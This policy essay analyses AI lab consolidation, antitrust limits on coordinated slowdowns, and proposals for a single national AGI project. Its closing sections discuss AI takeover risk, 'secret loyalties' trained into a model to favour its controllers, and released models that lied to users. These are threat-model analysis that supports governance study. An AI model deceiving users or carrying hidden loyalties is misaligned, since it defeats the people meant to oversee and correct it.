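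The EU may be moving somewhat towards a longer view of mergers. *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 take a more forward-looking approach to defining markets. The firm expects this approach to bring closer scrutiny of deals that remove young competitors, so a longer view could also weigh against a merger that would create a national champion.

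Germany's economics minister can approve a merger that the competition authority has blocked if the benefits to the whole economy outweigh the harm to competition. By law, the minister must also consider the firms' competitiveness abroad. The ministry used this power in 2002 to let the energy company E.ON take over Ruhrgas, the country's main gas importer. It doesn't apply to mergers large enough for the European Commission to review.

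### What a single firm would cost

The earlier export model left out home customers. This version includes them by assuming that the same firms also sell at home, where the price is again 100 minus total sales and production costs nothing. Customers gain the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay.

| Who sells in the home market | Price | Customers' gain | Home firms' profit |
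| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three home firms | 25 | 2,813 | 1,875 |
| One champion | 50 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Three home firms and a foreign firm | 20 | 3,200 | 1,200 |
| One champion and a foreign firm | 33.3 | 2,222 | 1,111 |

Without a foreign seller, the merger costs customers 1,563 and raises profits by 625. With a foreign seller, customers lose 978 and the home firms earn slightly less. A foreign rival therefore reduces the harm to customers but also removes the profit gain that might have partly offset that harm. The model leaves out any cost savings from the merger, which could be large if the laboratories stopped training similar models separately.

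A champion would also have less to gain from a better product. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist's new product partly replaces sales the monopolist already has. If the old product earns 60 and the new one would earn 100, the monopolist gains 40 from inventing it, while a newcomer would gain up to 100. The threat of losing customers to a foreign laboratory would restore some of the champion's incentive.

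A national champion might make it harder for new firms to enter. Its exclusive contracts and first claim on scarce chips would leave few contracts or chips for startups, and dissatisfied researchers would have no second domestic laboratory to join. South Korea's Motif got into the national contest only because there was an extra place to fill.

The political harm from concentration is harder to measure. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that as the government builds AI into more of its work, it will have stronger reasons to protect its suppliers from setbacks, until they become too big to fail. The government can discipline a supplier more easily when it has several. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to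 its newest models. American customers could still turn to OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the department might have hesitated.

### Deals that avoid merger review

The leading laboratories have not merged with each other, but large companies have absorbed several smaller AI firms without buying them. In 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, including its chief executive, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that year, and Google made one with Character.AI.

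American law requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets before they complete them. Hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence usually don't count as such purchases. Mayer Brown reports that the British regulator reviewed the Inflection deal as a merger and cleared it, while the European Commission dropped its review on jurisdictional grounds. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that his agency was examining whether companies had to report such deals or had designed them to avoid doing so.

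These deals can consolidate the industry as much as a merger. Inflection had been training its own large models but stopped competing at the frontier once its staff left. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was an ordinary acquisition, but it left the number of American frontier laboratories unchanged because SpaceX did not already have one.

Investments also link companies that remain separate. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. An FTC staff report of January 2025 found that such partnerships could give the investor a share of revenue, some control, and access to sensitive technical information. Google competes with Anthropic but also profits from its success, so it probably loses less from an Anthropic win than a rival with no stake in it would. In Armstrong's model this would be lower enmity, which might make both firms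 more careful. Competition authorities would see the same link as giving the two firms a reason to compete less.

### What rival laboratories may agree on

Instead of merging, laboratories could agree on how to test their models or how quickly to develop them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts automatically condemn some of these, such as agreements between competitors to fix prices or cut output. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Companies can reduce the legal risk in several ways, some of which protect them much more than others.

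| Legal route | What it protects | Would it cover a limit on development speed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule of reason | Cooperation that does more good than harm to competition, but only once a court agrees | Probably not |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and the work of standards bodies, with lower damages | No |
| DOJ business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | A statement of whether the agency intends to act | Only if the agency agreed, and others could still sue |
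| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence in antitrust cases for acts within the approved agreement | Possibly, with the government's approval |
| Joint requests to government | Asking for a law, even one that hurts rivals | The request, but no private agreement to slow down |

The rule of reason can protect much ordinary safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares such work with sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which the DOJ and FTC said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Laboratories could share incident reports, weaknesses in their models and ways to defend them without discussing prices, customers or strategy. Talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of innovation come much closer to an agreement on output.

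A safety motive would not by itself make an agreement between laboratories to limit their pace legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, ruling that defendants cannot justify a restriction by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The argument for an agreement on pace is close to the one the Court rejected. Laboratories would have to show that their limit improved competition, perhaps because customers would buy more AI if they trusted it, and a ban on private research would be hard to defend that way.

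The DOJ has also treated an agreement to slow a technology as illegal. In 1969 it sued the big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to hold back pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Unlike the carmakers, who allegedly delayed a safety technology, AI laboratories would be delaying a dangerous one, but their agreement would also stop firms from competing to innovate.

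A company convicted under the Sherman Act can be fined $100 million or more, and individuals face up to ten years in prison. Customers and competitors can also sue for three times their losses, so if a court found that a joint delay had cost customers $2 billion, the laboratories would owe $6 billion.

#### Protection in advance

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lowers that risk for joint ventures. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and partners that notify the agencies within 90 days of signing pay only the actual losses, $2 billion in the example. A joint safety research laboratory would fit the act well. But the act excludes agreements that limit partners' other research, unless the limits are needed to protect confidential information. The partners could work together on alignment, but the act would not protect a promise to slow their separate work on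 capabilities.

A business review letter tells a company whether the DOJ currently intends to challenge a plan. Private plaintiffs and states can still sue, and the DOJ can change its mind. The DOJ relaunched its business review programme on 8 July 2026 and four weeks later withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A laboratory that relied on a letter when slowing development could lose its protection during the slowdown.

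Under the Defense Production Act, the government can invite companies to write a voluntary agreement if it finds a threat to national defence. The attorney general must find that no less restrictive arrangement would work, and officials supervise the meetings. Companies can then defend themselves in civil and criminal antitrust cases by showing that they acted within the agreement. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate to increase supply during the pandemic. Using it to hold back a technology would be new, and would require an administration that wanted a slowdown.

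Antitrust specialists mostly think these routes are enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of them for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether laboratories that agree to slow down need special protection. Most opposed an *antitrust exemption*, which would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One panellist noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected even to letting the agencies weigh safety against competition, because of the engineers' case and because the agencies might then weigh other social goals too.

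#### The European position

EU law is more explicit. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans, among others, agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield (2021) found that some proposals for cooperation between AI developers could conflict with these rules, and that companies could reduce the risk by designing the cooperation carefully.

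The Commission has enforced the ban on limiting technical development. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement.

Article 101 also allows an agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. The Commission used this exception in 1999 to allow an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling the least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers.

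A limit on AI development might qualify on similar grounds. Under the Commission's current guidelines, the benefits must reach the consumers the agreement harms, or a group that largely overlaps with them. Preventing a catastrophe would benefit AI users along with everyone else. The laboratories would still have to prove that the danger was real and that a milder agreement would not work. No court has ruled on an agreement like this, and companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions.

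### The dispute over Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Laboratories would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on "unchecked AI progress", and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *The American Conservative* quotes him as asking for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations.

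The waiver's scope is unclear. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as permission for competing laboratories to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Permission to discuss pace is much narrower than permission to agree on it, though companies that discuss their plans may slow down together without a formal agreement.

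Officials were sceptical. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Ferguson said, suggesting that the companies might be using both to keep competitors out. His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing law already covers dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that genuine safety cooperation is already legal. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern, and the DOJ was reportedly considering new guidance.

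These answers work well for sharing safety information but only partly address the pace of development. Kanter is right that each laboratory could slow down on its own, but in Gan's calibration one laboratory's restraint has far less effect than a common rule.

#### The cartel charge

The American Conservative calls the proposal a cartel. AI companies lose money because they have to keep spending to match each other, so a joint slowdown would let them spend less without falling behind. It compares the plan with the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which American industries wrote their own codes of competition, and with railways that supported published prices because publication exposed any railway that undercut the others. Embedded evaluators would similarly expose any AI company that broke the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the comparison. Its firms can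 sustain restraint only if they discover cheating quickly enough, and quick discovery would help a cartel just as much.

Other critics focus on who would benefit from a slowdown. According to an opinion column in Townhall, it would protect a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial pressure creates danger but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. He argues that the industry should not set its own pace. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*), Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request "a ruse". They propose structured safety talks as a temporary measure until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

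Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on its design. If a speed limit applied only to the most capable models, smaller laboratories could keep working at full speed and catch up, which would weaken a cartel. Fixed costs, by contrast, would favour the leaders. If every developer had to pay $50 million a year for audits, the cost would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and half the revenue of one earning $100 million. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes a similar objection in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. He says that large laboratories can absorb such costs but the makers of small custom models cannot. Exempting small developers would meet his objection, although safety advocates worry about small models too, because anyone can download and alter them.

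#### The accord and Congress

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not address the pace of development. The accord also provides for regular meetings between the signatories, but a White House agreement cannot suspend the antitrust laws. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of American oil companies for propping up petrol prices. The companies had argued that federal officials knew of the scheme and encouraged it, but the Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The signatories can discuss audits and security flaws with little risk, but they would have no special protection if they used the meetings to agree on release dates.

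*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, sets out five principles for a law, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The government could also block models it judged unsafe, and laboratories would have to meet safety thresholds before going further, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026). OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on the same day. Laboratories can lobby together for such a law without an antitrust exemption, because American courts protect joint requests to the government.

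Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of the principles but argues that companies could easily game the risk reports and that evaluators have not received the full access laboratories promised.

Eleven weeks after the first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any law must survive a presidential veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 and 56 seats, Democrats would need at least 31 Republican votes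 in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### An exemption or a government rule

An antitrust exemption allows laboratories to slow down together but doesn't require them to. A laboratory that refused could take customers from the others, and one that joined could later leave. A government rule also covers unwilling firms, which is why Amodei considers regulation the most effective method. He wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

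An antitrust exemption lets the laboratories decide whether to slow down, while regulation leaves that decision to the government. Suppose a month's delay is worth 3 to the laboratories in lower risk and 2 in lower spending, customers lose 10, and everyone else gains 4 in lower risk. The laboratories gain 5 and would agree to the delay, although society as a whole loses 1. If instead the delay is worth 1 to the laboratories in lower risk but costs them 2 in revenue, customers lose 3 and everyone else gains 20, the laboratories would refuse it, although society would gain 16. An exemption would allow the first delay and would not require the second. A government could choose correctly in both cases if it knew the numbers, but it would have to get most of them from the laboratories.

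One argument for an antitrust exemption is that companies could change an agreed limit within weeks as their understanding of the danger improved, whereas amending a statute could take years. Congress could narrow this gap by letting an agency adjust the limit. The executive can also act quickly without a statute, as it did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June, but that restriction ended within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart regard such methods as less accountable and less stable than legislation.

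Demis Hassabis has proposed something in between, an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. Such supervision can shield an industry's agreements from antitrust law, which is both the appeal and the danger of this arrangement. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed commissions for most of its history, and in 1975 the Supreme Court held that the SEC's supervision shielded the practice from antitrust law. The SEC had ended fixed commissions by then, but investors had paid them for decades. An AI body could limit the danger by setting rules only on safety and pace, with a public agency approving each one.

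An American antitrust exemption would not bind the European Commission, which could still investigate an agreement that delayed products in Europe. American companies would be in a stronger position if their own law required them to slow down, because they would not need to agree on anything with each other. Chinese laboratories could continue under either approach.

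## Proposals to pool national laboratories into one project

A government that merged its country's AI laboratories would no longer need rival domestic firms to agree on safety or pace. American proposals of this kind became prominent in 2024, mostly as a way to reach AGI before China. They differ greatly in what they would pool, and some plans that critics call nationalisation would pool only profits.

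### Four designs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the most ambitious design in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the government would take charge of AGI development within a few years. The leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democratic countries would form a coalition. His main argument was about security, as he thought a startup had no hope of withstanding all-out espionage by a foreign state.

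Also in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give their supplies top priority under defence procurement rules. The plan did not require laboratories to merge, since several could hold such contracts at once. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which quotes the recommendation, treats a single project under direct government control as the extreme end of a range of state involvement.

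Another design would pool only *pre-training*, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Forethought suggests a project that does pre-training and safety testing and must share models close to the frontier with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. A fuller version, proposed in the online discussion of Forethought's note, would have more than five companies compete to sell the models and would let the project do almost nothing beyond training, testing and sharing them. The companies could still race each other in reinforcement learning after pre-training, which now produces much of laboratories' progress.

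The fourth design is partial state ownership. On 5 June 2026, Donald Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, making Americans partners "in this revolution", according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies. In July, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that Sam Altman was suggesting a smaller version, in which each leading company would give 5 per cent of its shares to an American public fund. In every version, the laboratories would remain separate and could race as before.

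| Design | What it would pool | Legal powers it needs | Money it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Compute, staff and models | Consent to a merger or a new law, and approval of spending by Congress | Trillions of dollars |
| The commission's programme | Possibly nothing beyond public funding | Contracting authority from Congress | Multi-year federal funding |
| Pre-training project | Pre-training and safety tests | A law that stops everyone else from pre-training frontier models | Training costs, partly recovered by selling access |
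| Partial ownership | Some profits, perhaps some votes | Company consent, or a law if companies refuse | Anything from nothing to the price of the shares |

### Powers and money

An American president probably cannot nationalise a laboratory by order. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War, even though a strike threatened military supplies. Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation. Buying the leading laboratories would cost $3 trillion if that were their combined value. The half stake in Sanders's proposal would then be worth $1.5 trillion and the 5 per cent stake in Altman's $150 billion, although the companies would give Altman's share away.

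The Defense Production Act is the most likely legal basis for a pooled project without a new law. It lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before those of other customers, so the government could probably claim a large part of a laboratory's compute. Whether the act could force companies to merge or hand over their models is much less clear. During a contract dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly suggested that the act would let him take the company's technology on the Pentagon's terms, but no court has ruled on that.

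Training a model would cost less than buying the companies. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, a size that an earlier Epoch report had considered for the end of the decade. As a share of the economy, the project would cost less each year than NASA did during the Apollo programme, when the agency's budget peaked at about 0.7 per cent of national output, equivalent to a little over $200 billion a year today. Epoch also estimates that pooling existing compute, without much other help, would allow training runs of a given size about a year earlier.

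### Where American policy stands

The United States has not started to pool its laboratories. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in May 2026 and found no merger, no trillions of dollars from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act for such a project. Dubach called the findings provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

The government has instead become a shareholder in private companies. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted stakes in 41 companies, and most of the roughly $10 billion the government has committed went toward a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel (CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Earlier administrations usually bought shares during a war or crisis and with approval from Congress, as in the 2008 bank rescue. A Cato analyst told CBS that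 Trump's purchases had no such approval.

Trump has not committed to taking government stakes in AI laboratories. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that he told *TIME* "I might" when asked about the two companies. In November he said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, but *‘Maybe I should do it’* (Mint, 2026) reported no decision. He had also worried aloud that such a stake could expose the government to charges of insider trading.

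The United States already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax, so it loses money whenever regulation makes a laboratory less profitable. A small government stake would therefore change this incentive less than critics fear. But tax applies to every company, whereas a stake in one laboratory gives officials a reason to favour it over the others. If every leading laboratory gave up 5 per cent, as Altman suggested, officials would have less reason to favour one leader over another but more reason to protect all of them from newcomers.

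Some supporters of an early, well-designed project say that a single project is coming anyway. Forethought disagrees, arguing that rising training costs should reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If training cost each company $200 billion and the market was worth $500 billion, two companies could split the revenue and both profit. If one company threatened to pull far ahead by using AI to improve AI, the government could require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The government could also require the company to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). And the government can get the security it wants through contracts, as it does with weapons makers.

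### Private companies under government oversight

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for leaving AGI development to companies whose shares people worldwide can buy. Governments would regulate the companies and could block dangerous products or halt development of more advanced models until the companies met safety standards. Governments would also promise not to confiscate the companies or impose special taxes on them.

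Bostrom uses the defence industry as his model for government control without ownership. The United States owns almost none of Lockheed Martin or Northrop Grumman but has great influence over both. It is their main customer, decides who may see secret work, restricts exports, places its own staff in their factories and can block foreign investors. Bostrom thinks investors in AI companies would have more to fear than investors in weapons makers, because AI companies employ few people relative to their value, the public may blame them for lost jobs, and enormous profits would tempt politicians to seize them.

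Bostrom proposes giving many powerful people a financial reason to protect the companies. Foreign governments and citizens could buy shares, with a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. Investors in China would then share in the profits of an American success, which might make a race slightly less urgent. He accepts that this would not be enough for China to give up its own programmes today.

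Private ownership could also be less unequal than nationalisation as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people, owned a project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for world share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. But this comparison equates a financial stake with political influence. A poor American has a vote in a national project but could not afford any influence as a shareholder, and Bostrom's own example includes a class of shares with 1,000 votes each, some of which would go to founders.

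Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If there were only one, the government could waive antitrust law for it, subsidise it, or refuse everyone else a licence for frontier development, so a national champion could be privately owned.

The proposal is weakest if AI improves very quickly. Bostrom says ordinary rule-making would be too slow, so officials might have to take part in the company's oversight or form a partnership with it. The company and the state would then be closest when the technology was most powerful, which is what people who fear a government project want to avoid.

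#### The argument against state control

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every form of state control. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its analyst Adam Thierer rejects equity stakes and profit-sharing as well as outright takeovers. He argues that officials would have to decide which companies and technical ideas deserve support, and that companies would then compete for political favour instead of customers. He also thinks a centralised system would weaken the country against foreign rivals, because American technology has grown mainly through private experiments.

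Thierer's example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the board in the 1970s, concluded that it served the airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. But the board regulated private airlines and never owned them, so the case is more relevant to a common rule that lets officials decide which laboratories may enter the market than to a single public project.

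Thierer's recent evidence is closer to the proposals. The government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it power over certain decisions, and it used that power to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer fears similar pressure over the output of AI models. But the danger does not depend on ownership. He also describes officials threatening the licences of broadcasters the state does not own, and CBS News reports that the White House was instrumental in Nvidia's decision to reinstate its chief executive in November, when the government had no stake in the company.

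Thierer would use broad taxes and general regulation instead. He does not discuss what to do if competing laboratories risk everyone's survival, so his argument is most convincing to people who think that danger is small.

### One attempt at safety or several

The fullest analysis of a single project is a 2024 Forethought note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who also posted it on the forum LessWrong and debated it with readers there. They use *centralising* to mean either merging all the AGI projects or closing all but the leading one. They mostly treat Western projects as American ones, because they expect AGI to arrive too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to catch up.

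One project would end the race between American laboratories, but Davidson and Hadshar think the gain may be modest, because teams within the project might still compete and regulation could slow separate laboratories without a merger. Rivalry can also improve safety. Laboratories may examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

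One reader doubted that such a race to the top existed. The reader wrote that laboratories had published little safety research that competitors could use directly, and that their voluntary safety policies were weak. In 2025, after several companies had released models that blatantly lied, the reader added that customers had kept using them because they were capable. Davidson agreed that this was a reason to expect less from customers and said that he had become more worried about racing. But he did not expect an ordinary government-led project to do much better. He still thought that two projects were probably better than one, and probably better than six.

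The same reader's main objection was that, even without a race, each additional project adds a chance that somebody will build a dangerous system. Davidson replied that more projects also make it more likely that somebody will find a safe method. One careful laboratory could change what all the others do by sharing its solution, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power.

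Suppose each project has a 40 per cent chance of learning to build safe AGI and that the projects succeed or fail independently.

| Projects | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 40% | 40% |
| Two | 64% | 16% |
| Five | 92% | 1% |

If one safe project can protect the world from the others, the middle column matters and five projects are much better than one. But if one unsafe project is enough to cause a disaster, the last column matters and five are almost hopeless. The disagreement is mostly about whether AI makes attack easier than defence. The reader thought it does, and that the defences most likely to work, such as controlling who may use advanced chips, amount to centralisation anyway. Davidson thought one good project would help more for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons that could end the world.

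They also defined centralisation differently. The reader included strict regulation, in which one authority decides who may train which models. Davidson used the term only for a single project that does all the pre-training, because his main worry was sole control of a very powerful technology. Under his definition, a common rule could limit the number of gambles without giving one organisation that control.

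### How China might respond

Pooling compute might give the United States a larger lead over China, which would leave more time to be careful. But Forethought expects that an American project could prompt China to pool its laboratories too. Suppose the best American laboratory needs 24 months to reach some capability and the best Chinese one needs 30. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, pooling three equal American laboratories cuts the American time to about 14 months, and the lead grows from 6 months to 16. If China then pools four equal laboratories, it needs 15 months, and the lead shrinks to about one month.

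In practice China's laboratories are unequal, and a country that learns mainly from the leader gains less by pooling its own research. Bureaucracy might also slow the United States. A few readers thought this would be an advantage, since slower progress leaves more time for safety research. Davidson preferred deliberately reducing risk to a general loss of competence.

A single project could alarm China even if it made no technical progress. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs that often motivate a race: that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put survival first. They argue that if both are true, a race increases the risk of war between great powers, because a state that expects to lose the race has reason to fear for its survival.

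Announcing a national project could by itself give China a reason to go to war. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States gained decisive power, and 30 in a war that was certain to stop the American project. War becomes the smaller expected loss once China thinks the chance of American success is above 30 per cent. If China put that chance at 20 per cent while private companies were competing, and at 40 per cent after the president announced a national project, the announcement would push its estimate past the threshold. A real war might fail to stop the project, or China might lose more than 30 in it, and either would raise the threshold.

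China could also respond with measures short of war, such as blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman regard the situation as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, so they conclude that cooperation is possible and the better strategy. Their case against racing depends on their opponents' assumptions. Someone who thinks superintelligence would bring only an ordinary military advantage has less reason to fear a war over it, but also less reason to want a crash programme. A race between private companies carries the same dangers if China expects the American government to use whatever the companies build.

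The reason a government gives for the project could affect how rival states respond. One reader pointed out that Davidson and Hadshar assume the aim would be to beat China, when it could be to make AI safe. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that a safety aim would matter but thought it much less likely, given how American politicians talk about China. A project aimed at safety could also offer inspections or shared safety research, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise to win.

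Some readers wanted one global project instead. Davidson and Hadshar thought the case for merging the American and Chinese efforts was stronger than the case for merging American companies, because Washington can regulate rival companies at home but nobody can regulate a race between the two countries. They also thought the two governments were very unlikely to agree to a merger. A shared project would lose much of the security benefit, since people from both countries would see its work, and each government might run a secret project alongside it.

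### Security against theft

A single project has fewer systems to defend. One reader gave an example in which a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from one project. With three projects, the thief divides its effort and has a 33 per cent chance against each. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70 per cent. By this formula, three projects would be at least as secure as one only if each kept the chance of theft at or below about 21 per cent.

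The calculation assumes that the projects' defences fail independently and that all three have equally valuable models. If the same weakness exposed all three, the risk would stay at 33 per cent. If the least secure laboratory were a year behind the others, a thief would gain less from robbing it. A single project would also hold all the country's discoveries in one place, so one theft could take them all.

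The risk of a leak may depend more on the size of a project than on the number of projects. Davidson and Hadshar compared three laboratories of 100 people each with one national project of 1,000, because a government that wanted to beat China would probably hire many more staff. If each person had a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking the model weights, the chance of a leak would be 14 per cent with 300 people and 39 per cent with 1,000. Both the national project and separate laboratories could reduce this risk by giving only a few people access to the weights.

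China might also try harder to steal from a national project. One reader objected that this confused the effect of pooling with the effect of greater capability. A pooled project might have more capable models on a given date, which would make them more tempting to steal, but models of equal capability should be equally tempting, and the pooled project would guard them better. Davidson and Hadshar replied that pooling would itself show China that the United States regarded AGI as decisive and intended to dominate. The reader found this plausible but called it a motive rather than a rational incentive, and Davidson and Hadshar changed the word in their note.

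They conclude that pooling is more likely to stop criminals and weaker states from stealing the weights than to stop China. Stronger defences would keep out most thieves, but China has the skill and would have more reason than anyone to keep trying.

The state could also protect separate laboratories. Davidson and Hadshar thought the government could bring two to five projects up to security level 4 and perhaps level 5, at which a project should withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They said they were not security experts. If only one project could reach that standard, this would be a strong argument for pooling, and they list it among the ways their conclusion could be wrong.

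### Control of the project

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No other American organisation would have both the expertise and the motive to expose abuses. People outside the project would have less access to advanced AI, because the project could keep its best systems for itself without losing customers to a competitor. The project would also work more closely with the president, who has limited time and can supervise one project more easily than five.

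Some critics of pooling worry most about a coup. The people running a single project could train the country's most capable AI to favour them secretly, which Davidson and Hadshar call a *secret loyalty*, and few outsiders would have the skill to notice. Competition does not remove this danger, since a chief executive could use a fierce race as an excuse to skip checks. But rival firms would have similar systems and could resist.

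There is historical evidence that large projects can escape oversight. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until President Roosevelt died in 1945. Secrecy would be even more valuable to an AI project, and the people running it would have tools for surveillance and propaganda that the bomb's makers lacked.

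Some readers thought that Davidson and Hadshar gave too much weight to human abuse of power. They argued that if AI systems are likely to escape human control, it matters less which humans built them. One reader would rather have almost any human group in charge than none. Davidson and Hadshar answered that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many people on the forum did.

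Suppose a single project would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth and add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk without pooling is 10 per cent, pooling removes 2 points and adds 3, so it makes things worse. If the risk is 40 per cent, pooling removes 8 points and adds 3, so it makes things better. The two effects cancel out at 15 per cent. Two people who agree about the effects of a single project could therefore disagree about whether to build one because they estimate the takeover risk differently.

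In some circumstances a single project could even spread power more widely. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a case in which competing American laboratories would get so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate the world, while a clumsy merged project would move more slowly and leave China some influence. They give this possibility little weight because it depends on so many conditions.

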